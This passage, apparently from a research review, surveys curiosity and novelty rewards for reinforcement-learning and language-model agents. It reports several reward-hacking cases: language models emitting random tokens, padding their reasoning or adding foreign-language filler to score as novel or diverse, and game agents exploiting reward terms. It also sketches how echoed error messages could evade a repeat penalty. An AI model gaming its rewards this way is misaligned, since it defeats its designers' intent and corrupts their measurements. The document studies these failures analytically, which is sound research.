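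With only ten pictures, the screen could never add more than ten to the count. A prediction-error bonus would still average log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, for every switch, compared with about 10 bits for 1,000 pictures. This bonus would be zero in the rooms once the model had learned them. Using fewer pictures therefore protects an agent that counts observations much better than one that maximises prediction error.

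### Features that the agent can influence

One remedy is to ignore whatever the agent cannot affect. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a network on *inverse dynamics*, the task of predicting which action the agent took between two consecutive observations. The network therefore tends to represent features that reveal the action and discard details such as leaves moving in the wind. A second network predicts the next observation in terms of these features, and its prediction error is the bonus.

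A channel-changing action defeats this filter because a new picture on the screen is good evidence that the agent pressed the button. Inverse-dynamics features were one of the two kinds Burda and colleagues tested in the maze, and the television slowed the agents that used them too. These features can also omit something important that the agent cannot immediately affect.

Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, found a similar failure without adding a television. In a 3D maze where goals were hard to find, ICM agents learned to fire their weapon until they ran out of ammunition, because firing produced images that were hard to predict. In a version without task rewards, the researchers measured how much of the map each agent covered. Agents with no bonus scored 191, while ICM agents scored 72. Removing the fire action raised the ICM score only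 to 87. In videos, these agents appeared to stay close to walls with varied textures, where a small movement changed the view a lot.

Savinov and colleagues proposed a bonus for reaching observations that are many steps from those the agent remembers from the same episode. A network estimates the number of steps, and the bonus is higher when none of the remembered observations is close. A new television picture is one step from the last, so the agent should get little for it. Agents with this bonus scored 475 for coverage. They could still be rewarded for variety that takes more effort to produce. If "close" means within five steps, flipping six independent switches in a row may count as reaching somewhere new.

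They also tested the bonuses with a screen covering the lower right quarter of the agent's view. In some versions, a special action changed the screen to a random picture from a set of 3, 10 or 30. In others, the screen showed static, which changed either at every step or only when the agent used the special action. The table gives average task scores over 30 runs, with 10 points for each goal reached. The "Map cells" agent was rewarded for the number of different map squares it visited in an episode, using position data that the other agents did not have.

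| Bonus | No screen | 3 pictures | 10 pictures | 30 pictures | Constant static | Switchable static |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 8.5 | 11.6 | 9.8 |
| ICM | 23.8 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Reachability, trained online | 41.6 | 24.3 | 26.6 | 18.5 | 28.2 | 18.9 |
| Map cells | 56.7 | 37.7 | 37.1 | 37.4 | 38.8 | 39.3 |

The first row makes the ICM results hard to interpret. An agent with no bonus gets no reward for watching the screen, yet its score fell by about the same proportion as the ICM agent's. Even the map-cell agent lost about a third of its score. The screen probably made the maze harder to see or learn, so a drop in score does not by itself show that the noise attracted the agent. The map-cell agent still did best in every condition, which shows how well a distinct-state count can work when the designer knows which part of the state matters.

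Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, found another problem with ICM in small grid worlds where the agent sees only what is in front of it. Turning reveals parts of the room that were not in the previous observation, so the model cannot predict them. Turning is also easy to identify from two consecutive views, so the inverse-dynamics task trains the network to keep the features that reveal it. The agents spent more of their time turning as the environments grew. ICM helped them in chains of three and four rooms, but with six rooms they did only slightly better than agents with no bonus.

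### Rewards for learning progress

A second remedy rewards *learning progress*, which is how much the agent's predictions improve. Static produces large errors that stay large, so the agent should earn nothing for watching it. Schmidhuber proposed this kind of reward in 1991, but deep reinforcement learning researchers were slow to adopt it, partly because it required a lot of computation. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) compared a version of learning progress with surprisal and found that both led to efficient exploration on several hard tasks. Surprisal did better than the other methods on a wide range of tasks, but the advantage of learning progress is unlikely to show on a benchmark without much noise.

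*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) introduced AMA, a related method that predicts both the next observation and how much it is likely to vary, then rewards only the error beyond the expected variation. In a grid-world test, one action replaced about half of the next observation with random values. Agents rewarded for plain prediction error visited far fewer states when this action was available, while AMA agents were almost unaffected.

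Hou and colleagues' method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), uses two networks. The dynamics model predicts the next observation, and the program records the logarithm of its mean squared error. An *error model* learns to predict, from the current observation and action, how large that logarithm would have been before the dynamics model's latest update. The bonus is the difference:

r = expected log error before the update − actual log error now

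Suppose the expected error for entering a room was 0.04 before the update and is now 0.02. The agent earns ln(0.04/0.02) = ln 2, or about 0.69. For a screen of static, the dynamics model can do no better than predict an average picture. Its error is about the same before and after the update, so the bonus averages zero.

The program works in cycles:

1. The agent acts, and the program stores the transition and the current model's error on it.
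2. The agent receives the bonus, or zero if the program has not yet stored enough errors.
3. After a fixed number of steps, the program trains the dynamics model on the stored transitions and the error model on the most recent errors.

The error model is needed because progress is hard to measure from single observations. One random picture may be closer than another to the prediction, which looks like progress even though the predictions haven't improved. Averaging over similar transitions reduces this problem, but the average is still an estimate. In the maze tests described below, the error model learned from a queue of only 100 recent transitions.

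Hou and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the bonus is at least proportional to the *information gain*, a measure of how much the data changed the model's beliefs, and is zero exactly when the gain is zero. This lower limit does not show that a larger bonus always means a larger gain, although they call the bonus a monotone indicator of information gain. The proof assumes independent Gaussian noise, and they acknowledge that it is hard to say what happens without that assumption.

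### Tests of Learning Progress Monitoring

The simplest test used pictures of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same picture, while a 1 was followed by a random picture of a digit from 2 to 9. The LPM bonus fell to zero for both transitions after about 150 training steps. The AMA bonus took about 400 steps and differed between the two transitions until then. The EDT bonus, which rewards distance in time from remembered states, stayed higher for the random pictures throughout.

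The second test measured how many of 2,176 possible states an agent visited in a three-room 3D maze without task rewards. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed static. In another, the agent's idle action replaced its view with a random photograph. A third had no noise. Over ten runs, LPM visited the most states in both noisy versions, averaging 1,434 with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the idle action. EDT visited the most without noise, averaging 1,276. LPM averaged about 1,269 without noise, assuming its reported overall average weights the three versions equally, so it visited more states with the noisy wall than without it. There is no obvious reason why noise should help, so small differences between methods in this test may not mean much.

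For a third test, Hou and colleagues used MountainCar, in which an agent drives a car in a valley. The state is the car's position and speed, which they divided into 100 bins. They added an action that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers instead of the car's real state. The table gives the percentage of bins visited, averaged over five runs. "Ensemble" rewards disagreement between several dynamics models, and EME uses a learned measure of the distance between states.

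| Bonus | Without noise | With noise | Relative fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12.4 |
| Ensemble | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33.1 |
| EDT | 82.2 | 53.5 | 34.9 |
| EME | 89.2 | 32.5 | 63.6 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 | 38.5 |
| AMA | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60.0 |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9 | 12.8 | 85.9 |

Inverse-dynamics features did almost as well as the best method without noise, but did worst when noise was added, as expected when the agent controls the noise. LPM lost the least coverage with noise, but four other methods covered more of the state space without it. LPM's lead over Ensemble with noise is also uncertain, because its results had a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points across only five runs. AMA lost 60 per cent of its coverage, although it had succeeded in the grid worlds.

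On three Atari games, each with and without an action that showed random photographs, LPM had the best score in four of the six cases. The noise reduced its score by 3.9 per cent on Space Invaders and 4.7 per cent on UpNDown, and made almost no difference on Ms Pac-Man. EME had the best score on Space Invaders without noise but scored nothing with it. On Montezuma's Revenge, LPM agents began to earn meaningful scores within 20 million steps, while RND agents needed 50 million.

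All these results come from the team that designed LPM, and no independent test of the method is known. Blad and colleagues discuss LPM but instead tested a simpler measure of learning progress, the change in average error between rounds of training. Their agent chose which of four groups of labelled pictures an image classifier would train on next. The proportion of unpredictable labels in each group ranged from none to 75 per cent. An agent rewarded for prediction error kept choosing the noisiest group, and the classifier's total error over training was 23 per cent higher than with random choices. An agent rewarded for learning progress avoided this, but its choices fluctuated, and the classifier took longer to reach the same final error than with random choices.

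Blad and colleagues' own method measures progress by how the model's parameters change. Noisy examples push the parameters in different directions that tend to cancel out, while learnable ones keep pushing them the same way. The bonus is larger when an example affects the parameters that are already changing steadily. Agents still solved the six-room task when this bonus replaced ICM's prediction error, but in the test with noisy labels the method did no better than random choice.

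A measure based on error can also miss progress, because a model's error may stay level for a long time and then fall suddenly. A bonus for improvement would be zero until the error fell. None of these methods checks whether the learning is useful. Blad and colleagues note that their method also rewards memorising arbitrary facts, so an agent could earn a bonus from a long, fixed sequence of television pictures until the model had learned it.

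### Rewards for low surprise

Some researchers have reversed the bonus. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, reward an agent for reaching states that are likely given what it has already seen:

r = log p(s′)

Here p is a probability model that the program keeps updating from the agent's experience. The idea is that in an unstable world, where things go wrong if the agent does nothing, the agent needs skill to keep its experience predictable. Berseth and colleagues report that their agents learned to play Tetris and Doom, kept a simulated humanoid from falling and escaped enemies in a maze, all without a task reward.

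In a calm world, an agent can satisfy the same reward by doing nothing. Researchers call this the *dark room problem*, because an agent in a dark, quiet room has no reason to leave. On a Life board, the agent could let every cell die and leave the board empty, which would give the lowest possible distinct-state count from then on.

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that chooses between seeking and avoiding surprise. Earlier methods had alternated between the two on a fixed schedule. Here the program picks one at the start of each episode and then scores the choice by how much it changed the entropy H of the states visited, compared with an agent that acts at random:

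score = |H(agent) − H(random)| / H(random)

It tends to repeat choices with high scores but sometimes tries the other one. The reasoning is that an agent that can raise or lower entropy far more than random actions do must have some control over its environment.

In a still maze, agents that sought surprise found the goal, while agents that avoided surprise stood in place. In Tetris, avoiding surprise worked better. The adaptive agent learned the suitable strategy in both. In a simplified version of Freeway, it also did about as well as an agent trained on the task reward. In simplified versions of Seaquest and Space Invaders, good play had little effect on entropy, so neither strategy helped much.

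Another test shows that an agent can control entropy without behaving usefully. The agent moved among butterflies that flew at random, and catching them made the world more predictable. When butterflies were scarce, a random agent caught few, so the adaptive agent could change entropy most by catching them, and it caught almost all of them. When they were plentiful, even a random agent caught many. The adaptive agent could then change entropy more by avoiding the butterflies, so it learned to avoid them.

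## Trials with language-model agents and software

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. To use one as an agent, researchers give it a description of its situation, treat its reply as a command, and show it the result. A program can easily check whether a piece of text has appeared before, but an agent that writes text can produce new text very easily.

### Penalising repeated observations

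Dupty and colleagues used a penalty for repeated observations, which matches the distinct-observation count when episodes have a fixed length. They tested it on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, small by current standards, in two environments. ALFWorld describes a house in text, and the agent types commands such as "go to fridge 1" to find an object, sometimes clean or cool it, and put it somewhere. WebShop is a simulated online shop with a million products, where the agent looks for one that fits a customer's request. Episodes last at most 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop.

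The program compares each new observation, character for character, with every earlier one in the episode. ALFWorld replies "Nothing happens." to every command that is impossible at that moment. Every such reply after the first in an episode incurs the penalty, whichever command caused it, so the agent has a reason to avoid impossible commands in general.

The penalty for each repeat was 1/40 of the reward for success, so an agent that saw nothing new in 50 steps would lose 1.25 times that reward. A penalty of 1/10 made training unstable, and one of 1/100 made no difference, so the method needs some tuning.

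After 300 training steps, the agent succeeded in 94.0 per cent of ALFWorld episodes. GiGPO, an earlier method for training language-model agents, reached 86.7 per cent with the same base model, but Dupty and colleagues took that figure from the GiGPO paper. They also trained a GiGPO agent themselves and tested both agents on the same 128 episodes. The penalised agent succeeded in 95.3 per cent and the GiGPO agent in 89.1 per cent, a difference of eight episodes. In houses that neither agent had seen in training, the success rates were 94.5 and 82.8 per cent.

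The two agents differed in their learning algorithm as well as in the penalty. A cleaner comparison used two agents with the same algorithm, settings and random seed, one with the penalty and one without. The table gives their results in per cent after 100 training steps.

| Measure | Seen houses, no penalty | Seen houses, penalty | New houses, no penalty | New houses, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
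| Episodes that succeeded | 39.1 | 57.8 | 34.4 | 52.3 |
| Steps with a repeated observation | 59.3 | 37.0 | 61.8 | 36.6 |
| Moves to a place already visited | 68.6 | 41.3 | 68.7 | 42.3 |
| Episodes in which the agent found the object | 76.6 | 87.5 | 64.8 | 85.9 |

The fall in repeated observations shows only that the agent learned to avoid the penalty. The rise in success matters more because it suggests that the new observations were useful. The timing supports this. After 50 training steps, the penalised agent already repeated fewer observations (51.5 per cent against 66.1), but both agents succeeded in about 21 per cent of their training episodes, and the gap in success opened later. But Dupty and colleagues trained only one agent per setting, so they cannot say how much of the gap would recur with another random seed.

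The fully trained penalised agent also failed differently from the GiGPO agent. In its failed episodes in seen houses, 27 per cent of observations were repeats, compared with 72 per cent for the GiGPO agent, and it kept finding new things until it ran out of time. It failed only six times in that test, but those episodes show that an agent can avoid most repeats without getting closer to the goal.

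On WebShop, the penalised agent succeeded in 78.3 per cent of episodes, compared with 65.0 per cent in the GiGPO paper. But its rate of repetitive actions was 40.83 per cent, only slightly below the 43.25 per cent of the GiGPO agent that Dupty and colleagues trained. In ALFWorld, that rate had fallen from 45.31 to 11.53 per cent.

The measure itself may be part of the explanation. It counts a step as repetitive if either the action or the observation has occurred before, so an agent that clicks "next page" twice is counted as repeating itself, even though it sees new products and receives no penalty. WebShop episodes also lasted only about five steps, so there were few repeats to remove. Either way, less repetition is unlikely to explain most of the gain in success. Dupty and colleagues ran the controlled comparison only in ALFWorld, so the WebShop gain could also come from the learning algorithm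 or its settings.

### When the environment echoes the agent

Dupty and colleagues argue that exact matching is hard to game because the agent controls its actions but not the text of its observations, so it can avoid the penalty only by reaching a different state. But their method defines the state as the set of observations the agent has received so far, so any new text creates a new state and the claim is true by definition. The claim is substantive only if "state" means the condition of the environment itself, such as where a mug is.

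An agent can avoid penalties for repeated states without accomplishing anything if the environment repeats what the agent types. Suppose an agent at a command line types a command that doesn't exist, and the computer replies with an error message that quotes it. If the agent types "abc1", then "abc2", then "abc3", every message is new. After 50 such commands it has received no penalties, whereas an agent that typed "abc1" 50 times would have received 49. A search page that displays the query above an empty list of results would allow the same trick.

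ALFWorld prevents this because its reply to an impossible command never varies. Dupty and colleagues state that assumption when they explain how the penalty discourages impossible commands. They acknowledge that free-form or noisy observations need a more sophisticated comparison, such as a numerical measure of text similarity. Such a measure would probably treat the numbered error messages as the same observation. But it would need a threshold, and a loose one could also treat reports of two different missing files as the same.

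Exact matching can also err in the other direction, because different states can produce the same text. An agent may check a closed fridge while looking for a mug and return later with the mug to cool it. If the description mentions only the closed door, the agent receives a penalty for a necessary trip. The penalty is 1/40 of the success reward, so it does little harm.

The trick with numbered commands follows from how the penalty works, but there is no easy way to try it in either test environment. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a trained agent would find it.

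### Code coverage as a measure of novelty

A designer can avoid the echo by monitoring which code runs instead of what appears on the screen. *Code coverage* records which parts of a program have run at least once. A command line usually runs the same code to report an unknown command, whatever word it quotes, so a second misspelling usually adds no coverage.

Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, used this measure to train JAMEL, an agent that explores web applications. After each step t, a program adds up the lines, branches, statements and functions of the application's code that have run so far. Call this total C(t). The reward is

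r = 1 if C(t) > C(t − 1), and 0 otherwise

Tian and colleagues keep the record of visited states when the browser returns to the start page, because an agent could otherwise collect the same reward again after each reset, much as the Atari agents did by losing lives.

Code coverage is a very coarse state abstraction. A page with 20 independent checkboxes has over a million configurations, and an agent could go through them all, as the block counter does on a Life board. If every checkbox uses the same code, coverage stops rising once the agent has ticked and cleared one of them. But a program that runs the Game of Life also uses the same few lines for every board, so coverage would soon stop rising there too and would not distinguish a single blinker from an intricate collision. The measure suits web applications because a new feature tends to have its own code.

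The yes-or-no reward also favors many small discoveries over one large one. An action that opens a large new section and runs 400 new lines earns one point, while five buttons that each run one new line earn five. If an agent can reach the same code in one step or in several, it earns more by taking several. Because the score counts only the steps that run new code, an agent could score well while leaving much of the application unexplored.

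JAMEL had little opportunity to learn this, because Tian and colleagues did not train it by reinforcement learning. They had a general-purpose language model explore 86 applications and used the reward to choose which of its actions JAMEL should imitate. They kept each episode up to the last step that earned a point and discarded episodes that earned none. If the last point came at step 18 of 30, for example, JAMEL learned from the first 18 steps, including those that found nothing. This produced about 24,000 training examples. They leave reinforcement learning to future work, so their experiment does not show what an agent would do to maximise coverage by trial and error.

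JAMEL was then tested on ten other applications, with 50 steps in each. JAMEL stores every earlier step as a single list of numbers, while the two agents based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reread their full history at each step. MAI-UI and Mobile-Agent are smaller agents built to operate apps. The table gives the average number of steps that ran new code and the average amount of text and image data each agent read per step.

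| Agent | Steps that ran new code | Tokens read per step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, text only | 19.9 | 37,878 |
| Gemini, text and screenshots | 20.9 | 46,521 |
| JAMEL | 20.7 | 2,122 |
| MAI-UI | 8.4 | 5,960 |
| Mobile-Agent | 5.9 | 5,864 |

With one 50-step session per application, the differences among the top three are too small to rank them. JAMEL's lower token use is much clearer. Its lead over the other small agents could come from its memory or its training, since it was the only one of them trained to imitate thousands of steps of exploration. Tian and colleagues did not test the same model without the memory.

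JAMEL got stuck for long stretches in Pinduoduo, a shopping application that often covers the page with pop-up windows. The agent kept clicking buttons that looked available but didn't respond, since they were behind a pop-up. On a video site and a fitness application, all the agents stopped finding new code early, probably because those applications had less to find.

### Counting the states of a chain of reasoning

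Language models that solve hard problems often write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. In *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) treat this text as a trajectory and ask how many different states it visits. They want the model to try several approaches, check them, and go back when one fails.

The full state is everything the model has written so far, so no state can repeat. Wang and colleagues therefore use a state abstraction that keeps only the last ten tokens, so two points in the text count as the same state if the same ten tokens precede both. A chain of L tokens contains L − 9 sequences of ten tokens, so it can have at most L − 9 distinct states. The model in effect chooses its own horizon, and it can raise this limit by writing a longer chain.

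The first attempt used the count of distinct ten-token sequences as the reward. The count rose sharply, and then the model began to produce random characters and irrelevant fragments of LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. Its accuracy on mathematics problems fell. A string of 1,000 random tokens almost never repeats a sequence of ten, so it gets the maximum score of 991. A careful proof scores lower because it restates its variables and formulas. The model learned to produce trivial novelty without being shown how. Of the experiments with language models here, this one is closest to the forum proposal.

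Wang and colleagues then replaced the count with two simpler terms. The first applies only when the answer is wrong:

r = −η × (target length − actual length), or 0 if the chain reaches the target

The target is the length of the original model's answer to that problem plus a fixed increase, and η is 0.3/9,000. A wrong answer that stops 900 tokens short of the target therefore loses 0.03 points, while a correct answer earns 1 point. The second term penalizes using the same ten-token sequence more than ten times. The length term is meant to raise the limit on the number of distinct states the model can visit, and the repetition penalty is meant to make it visit more of them.

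A model could satisfy both terms by padding. Suppose it has a wrong answer and is 3,600 tokens short of the target. It could write a 400-token paragraph and copy it nine times. As long as the paragraph does not repeat itself, no ten-token sequence would appear more than ten times, so the model would avoid both penalties. It could also pad without copying by rewording the problem, listing numbers or commenting on its difficulty. Padding adds no reward when the answer is correct, and a correct answer always gets more reward than a wrong one, so the model still has good reason to solve the problem if it can.

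Wang and colleagues looked for padding. With the length term alone, chains became extremely long and the share of distinct sequences in them dropped steeply, which they call "thought padding". Adding the repetition penalty kept that share higher and gave the best accuracy. The model fell into repetitive loops when they demanded 8,000 extra tokens at once, but it improved steadily with increases of 100 or 500 tokens.

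They also varied the number of repetitions allowed before the penalty applied. Average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems was 52.7 per cent with a limit of ten, 51.5 per cent with a limit of six or 15, and 49.9 per cent without either term. Wang and colleagues speculate that the looser limit of 15 let the model meet the length target with repetitive text, but the stricter limit of six lowered accuracy by the same amount.

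All these tests detect repetitive padding, but varied filler would pass because any text that keeps changing has a high share of distinct ten-token sequences. To address this, Wang and colleagues had another language model draw the structure of the reasoning in 40 samples from a mathematics competition. The average number of branches at each point rose from 2.15 to 2.30, and the longest path from 13.8 steps to 14.75. They take the extra branches as evidence that the model was not merely padding. This evidence is weak because the increases and the sample are small, and a longer text gives the judging model more places to find a branch.

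The gain in accuracy is more persuasive. With the main training algorithm, the two terms raised average accuracy on the mathematics problems from 49.4 to 53.8 per cent, so at least some of the extra text probably helped, though the gain does not show how much was filler. A more direct test would replace parts of the reasoning with unrelated text of the same length and see whether the answers got worse.

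### Diversity rewards and rewording

Other researchers reward a language model for giving different answers to the same question. Training for quality alone tends to make a model's answers more alike, which is a drawback for brainstorming or for problems that may take many attempts. These rewards are based on differences between separate answers, whereas the distinct-state count measures variety within a single run. In both cases, the designer must choose what to treat as different.

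Counting words is the simplest option. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, tested scoring each answer by the share of its four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer to the same question. They multiplied this share by a quality score, which for mathematics was 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 otherwise.

The model often raised its diversity score by adding text in another language or remarks about how hard the problem was. Suppose a correct solution contains 100 four-word sequences and half of them also appear in other answers, so its diversity score is 0.5. If the model adds 300 new sequences in another language, the score rises to 350/400, or 0.875, although the solution is the same. Multiplying the score by quality does not prevent this, because the final answer is still correct.

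Li and colleagues replaced the word count with a classifier, a second model trained to predict whether two answers mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. If two of four jokes about programming use the same pun, those two each score 2/3 and the other two score 1. The table shows results for a model with four billion parameters, averaged over four sets of competition problems.

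| Training reward | Correct on a single attempt (%) | Correct at least once in 128 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 23.4 | 53.4 |
| Correctness × new four-word sequences | 22.5 | 54.5 |
| Correctness × difference in meaning | 26.9 | 61.0 |

Rewarding new wording slightly lowered accuracy on a single attempt, while rewarding new meaning raised it. What counted as new made more difference than whether diversity was rewarded.

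The classifier also has weaknesses. In one example, a user asked where to shop for a wallet and wanted a single suggestion without reasons. The original model replied "Amazon" four times. The trained model suggested a wider range of shops, naming Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and then Bellroy again, but gave several lines of reasons each time. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ, although the user had asked for none. The benchmark they use to measure diversity in ordinary conversation relies on the same human judgements as the classifier, so it may miss the classifier's mistakes.

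In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for correct final answers and for varied *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each answer. The model learned to answer the question correctly and then add random or irrelevant text. They then replaced the simple correctness check with a separate model that scored the quality of the response. They list this as a limitation, because many reasoning tasks rely on simple checks of the final answer.

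Chen and colleagues also had to choose how to combine the differences between answers. If difference is 1 minus similarity, and similarity runs from −1 to 1, four completely unrelated answers have an average difference of 1. Two pairs of identical answers with opposite embeddings have an average of about 1.33, even though the model gave only two different answers. When they rewarded the average difference between recommendations of cities to visit, two cities dominated. Their preferred measure is the volume spanned by the embeddings, treated as arrows, which is zero if any two are identical. Rewarding this volume produced the widest range of cities.

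Some methods limit how much reward a model can gain from diversity. The method in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) caps the diversity reward and gives it only for correct solutions. A model can still gain some reward by adding filler to a correct solution, but the cap limits how much. The method in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards diversity only above a quality threshold and penalizes excessive length, the wrong language and stray formatting. These penalties would discourage the tricks that Li and colleagues saw, but a designer has to know or guess a trick before writing a penalty for it.

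In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), several language models talked to one another at length and were rewarded for messages that differed in meaning from their own recent messages, the start of the conversation and the other models' replies. Measured diversity rose within and between conversations. The reward moved the models to new subjects, but they soon stopped adding much new vocabulary, and each conversation seemed to settle into its own subject area, with a lot of repeated wording.

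## Reports of single training runs

Much of what people know about novelty-seeking agents comes from someone training one and describing what it did. Such a report can show that a behaviour is possible, but it is weak evidence of how common the behaviour is, because the author may have trained only one or two agents and is more likely to write up a strange failure than a dull one. It can also be hard to tell whether the novelty reward caused the behaviour if the author didn't train a second agent on a different reward.

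### Agents that edit a Life-like board

The environment closest to the forum questioner's plan is CARLE, which Davis (2021) introduced in *Carle's Game*. It simulates the Game of Life and 262,143 related sets of rules. By default the board is a torus of 128 by 128 cells, and before each generation the agent can flip any cells within a 64 by 64 area. Flipping every cell in that area clears the whole board. CARLE gives no reward of its own, but Davis supplied several optional rewards for training. Davis planned to judge entries to a public contest by vote, because judging a machine's creativity is likely to be as subjective as judging an artist's.

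In one experiment, Davis combined two of these rewards, hoping agents would learn to build gliders. One was a random network distillation (RND) bonus for unfamiliar boards, and the other was a speed reward based on how far the centre of mass of the living cells moved between generations. The speed calculation treated every living cell inside the editing area as being at the centre of the board. Instead of Conway's rules, the experiment used rules under which a dead cell came alive with three, six or eight living neighbours and a living cell survived with two, four or five.

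Agents that could only set the starting pattern found several patterns that produced gliders and one that produced a puffer, a moving pattern that leaves debris behind. In preliminary runs with the speed reward alone and few candidate patterns at a time, the search often got stuck and found nothing that moved. The novelty bonus may therefore have helped, but Davis reports no comparison in which only the bonus changed.

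Agents that could edit the board at every step found easier ways to score. Some kept switching on cells near the edge of the editing area, which made living cells appear and disappear just outside it and shifted the centre of mass each time. Others drew a line of cells along the edge, which set off an outward wave. One type of agent also learned to clear the board, which moved the centre of mass back to the middle in a single step. It could earn about ten times the average reward of an ordinary glider by alternating between clearing the board and making waves.

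The forum proposal could likewise mean choosing a starting pattern or editing the board throughout, and in this experiment only the agents restricted to a starting pattern built what the designer intended. But all these tricks exploited the speed reward, so the experiment does not show an agent exploiting the novelty bonus. The flickering edge might also have produced many distinct states, but Davis did not count them. Davis called the strategies "frustratingly unintended" and did not report a fix.

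### Novelty signals without an agent

Davis also tested novelty bonuses on boards that no agent could change. The blog post *How to Break Your Random Network Distillation* describes three ways to make an RND bonus useless on a Life board:

- **Networks that see only small neighbourhoods:** Davis built both networks from layers that look at 3 by 3 blocks of cells. Such a block has only 512 possible arrangements, so a predictor with a single layer of this kind can soon learn them all, and no board looks new after that.
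- **Weights too close to zero:** the fixed random network then gives almost the same output, about 0.5, for every board. The predictor only has to learn that number.
- **A new random network in each episode:** a bug in Davis's code replaced the fixed network at every restart. The bonus rose each time because the predictor had to start again, even if the board was familiar.

Davis repaired the bonus by spreading the random weights more widely, keeping the random network fixed, and adding layers that take in the whole board. The test board held a glider gun and an eater that destroyed each glider, so the board repeated every 30 generations. Once the predictor had learned this cycle, Davis removed the eater. The gliders then travelled around the torus and destroyed the gun, and the bonus rose as the board became chaotic.

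The distinct-state count would also be higher if the machine broke, because the working machine only repeats its 30 states and the collapse adds new ones. An agent rewarded either way could therefore gain by breaking the machine. But the agent in this test could not act, so the test shows how the bonus responds to a breakdown, not that an agent would learn to cause one.

The repair had a side effect in *Carle's Game*, where the RND bonus jumped whenever a puffer left one edge of the board and reappeared on the opposite side, because the layers that take in the whole board are sensitive to position. Davis also supplied a bonus based on an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses each board and tries to reconstruct it, with the reconstruction error as the reward. This network had no position-sensitive layers, so a pattern should earn the same bonus wherever it is. This is similar to treating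 boards that differ only by a shift as the same state, so a designer who chooses the layers also chooses that state abstraction, perhaps without noticing.

In a later post, *Update 2021-07-27* (2021), Davis compared two bonuses based on a network that tried to predict the board from its state five generations earlier. The prediction bonus was high when the network succeeded, and the surprise bonus was high when it failed. The prediction bonus rose and then levelled off as the network learned to follow a lone glider. It fell when Davis added an acorn, a long-lived seven-cell pattern, and recovered when the debris settled into still lifes and oscillators. The bonus was higher for a lone glider than for the settled debris, probably because empty cells are the easiest to predict. An agent could therefore get a very high prediction bonus by watching one glider circle the board indefinitely.

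The surprise bonus was higher for chaotic boards, even though the rules involve no chance. It was also higher for boards with many living cells, including static ones. In one test, a coral-like pattern stopped changing, but the bonus stayed high for a long time when the predictor learned from batches of 16 examples, and never fell when it learned from batches of two. The distinct-state count would have stopped rising as soon as the pattern stopped changing, so a learned measure of surprise is not always a good substitute for that count.

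Based on the reward curves, Davis warned that badly chosen settings could lead an agent to stare endlessly at a static pattern or to seek out noise. The post includes a command for training an agent on the surprise bonus but does not report the result of such a run.

### Screens and coordinates in Pokémon Red

Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy game in which the player walks between towns, catches creatures and uses them in battles. He described the project in a video, *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* (2023). According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, the agent initially received a point whenever the screen showed noticeably different pixels.

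The agent sometimes stopped to watch the slight animation of water. This novelty was trivial because the picture changed although the character had not gone anywhere new, much as the clock in MiniHack made old places look new. GamesRadar does not report how many runs this happened in or how long the agent stayed. With the same reward, the agent still got from the starting town through a forest to the town with the first *gym*, where the player must defeat a strong opponent called Brock.

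Rewarding new screens also gave the agent no reason to fight, so it ran away from every battle. Whidden added a reward for the total level of the agent's team. The agent then fought and caught creatures, but it also bought Magikarp, a notoriously weak creature, more than 10,000 times, because each purchase added five levels to the total.

The agent later reached Mt. Moon, a cave on the way to the second gym, but never found the way out. GamesRadar attributes this to the cave's similar-looking passages. If that is right, the screen comparison treated new places as familiar, the opposite of its earlier error, when moving water made a familiar place look new.

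In the second version of *PokemonRedExperiments*, Whidden (publishing as PWhiddy) replaced the comparison of screens with a reward based on the character's coordinates. Moving water does not change the coordinates, and passages that look alike have different coordinates. The new version trains faster, uses less memory and reaches Cerulean City, which lies beyond Mt. Moon. Whidden made other changes at the same time, so the new reward may not account for all the improvement.

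Whidden also worked on a more systematic study, *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025). The agent earned 0.005 points for each new coordinate in an episode and 2 points for each completed event, such as an important battle or a step in the story, so one event was worth 400 new coordinates. It also earned rewards for healing and for its team's level. The researchers trained each version five times and compared it with 30 playthroughs by skilled people. The table gives averages, with progress measured by seven milestones.

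| Player | Coordinates visited | Milestones reached | Defeated Brock (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled people | 1,997 | 7.00 | 100 |
| Agent with all rewards | 4,275 | 4.19 | 99 |
| Agent without the healing reward | 5,637 | 3.94 | 99 |
| Agent with ten times the coordinate reward | 3,284 | 1.04 | 4 |
| Agent without the coordinate reward | 35 | 0.00 | 0 |

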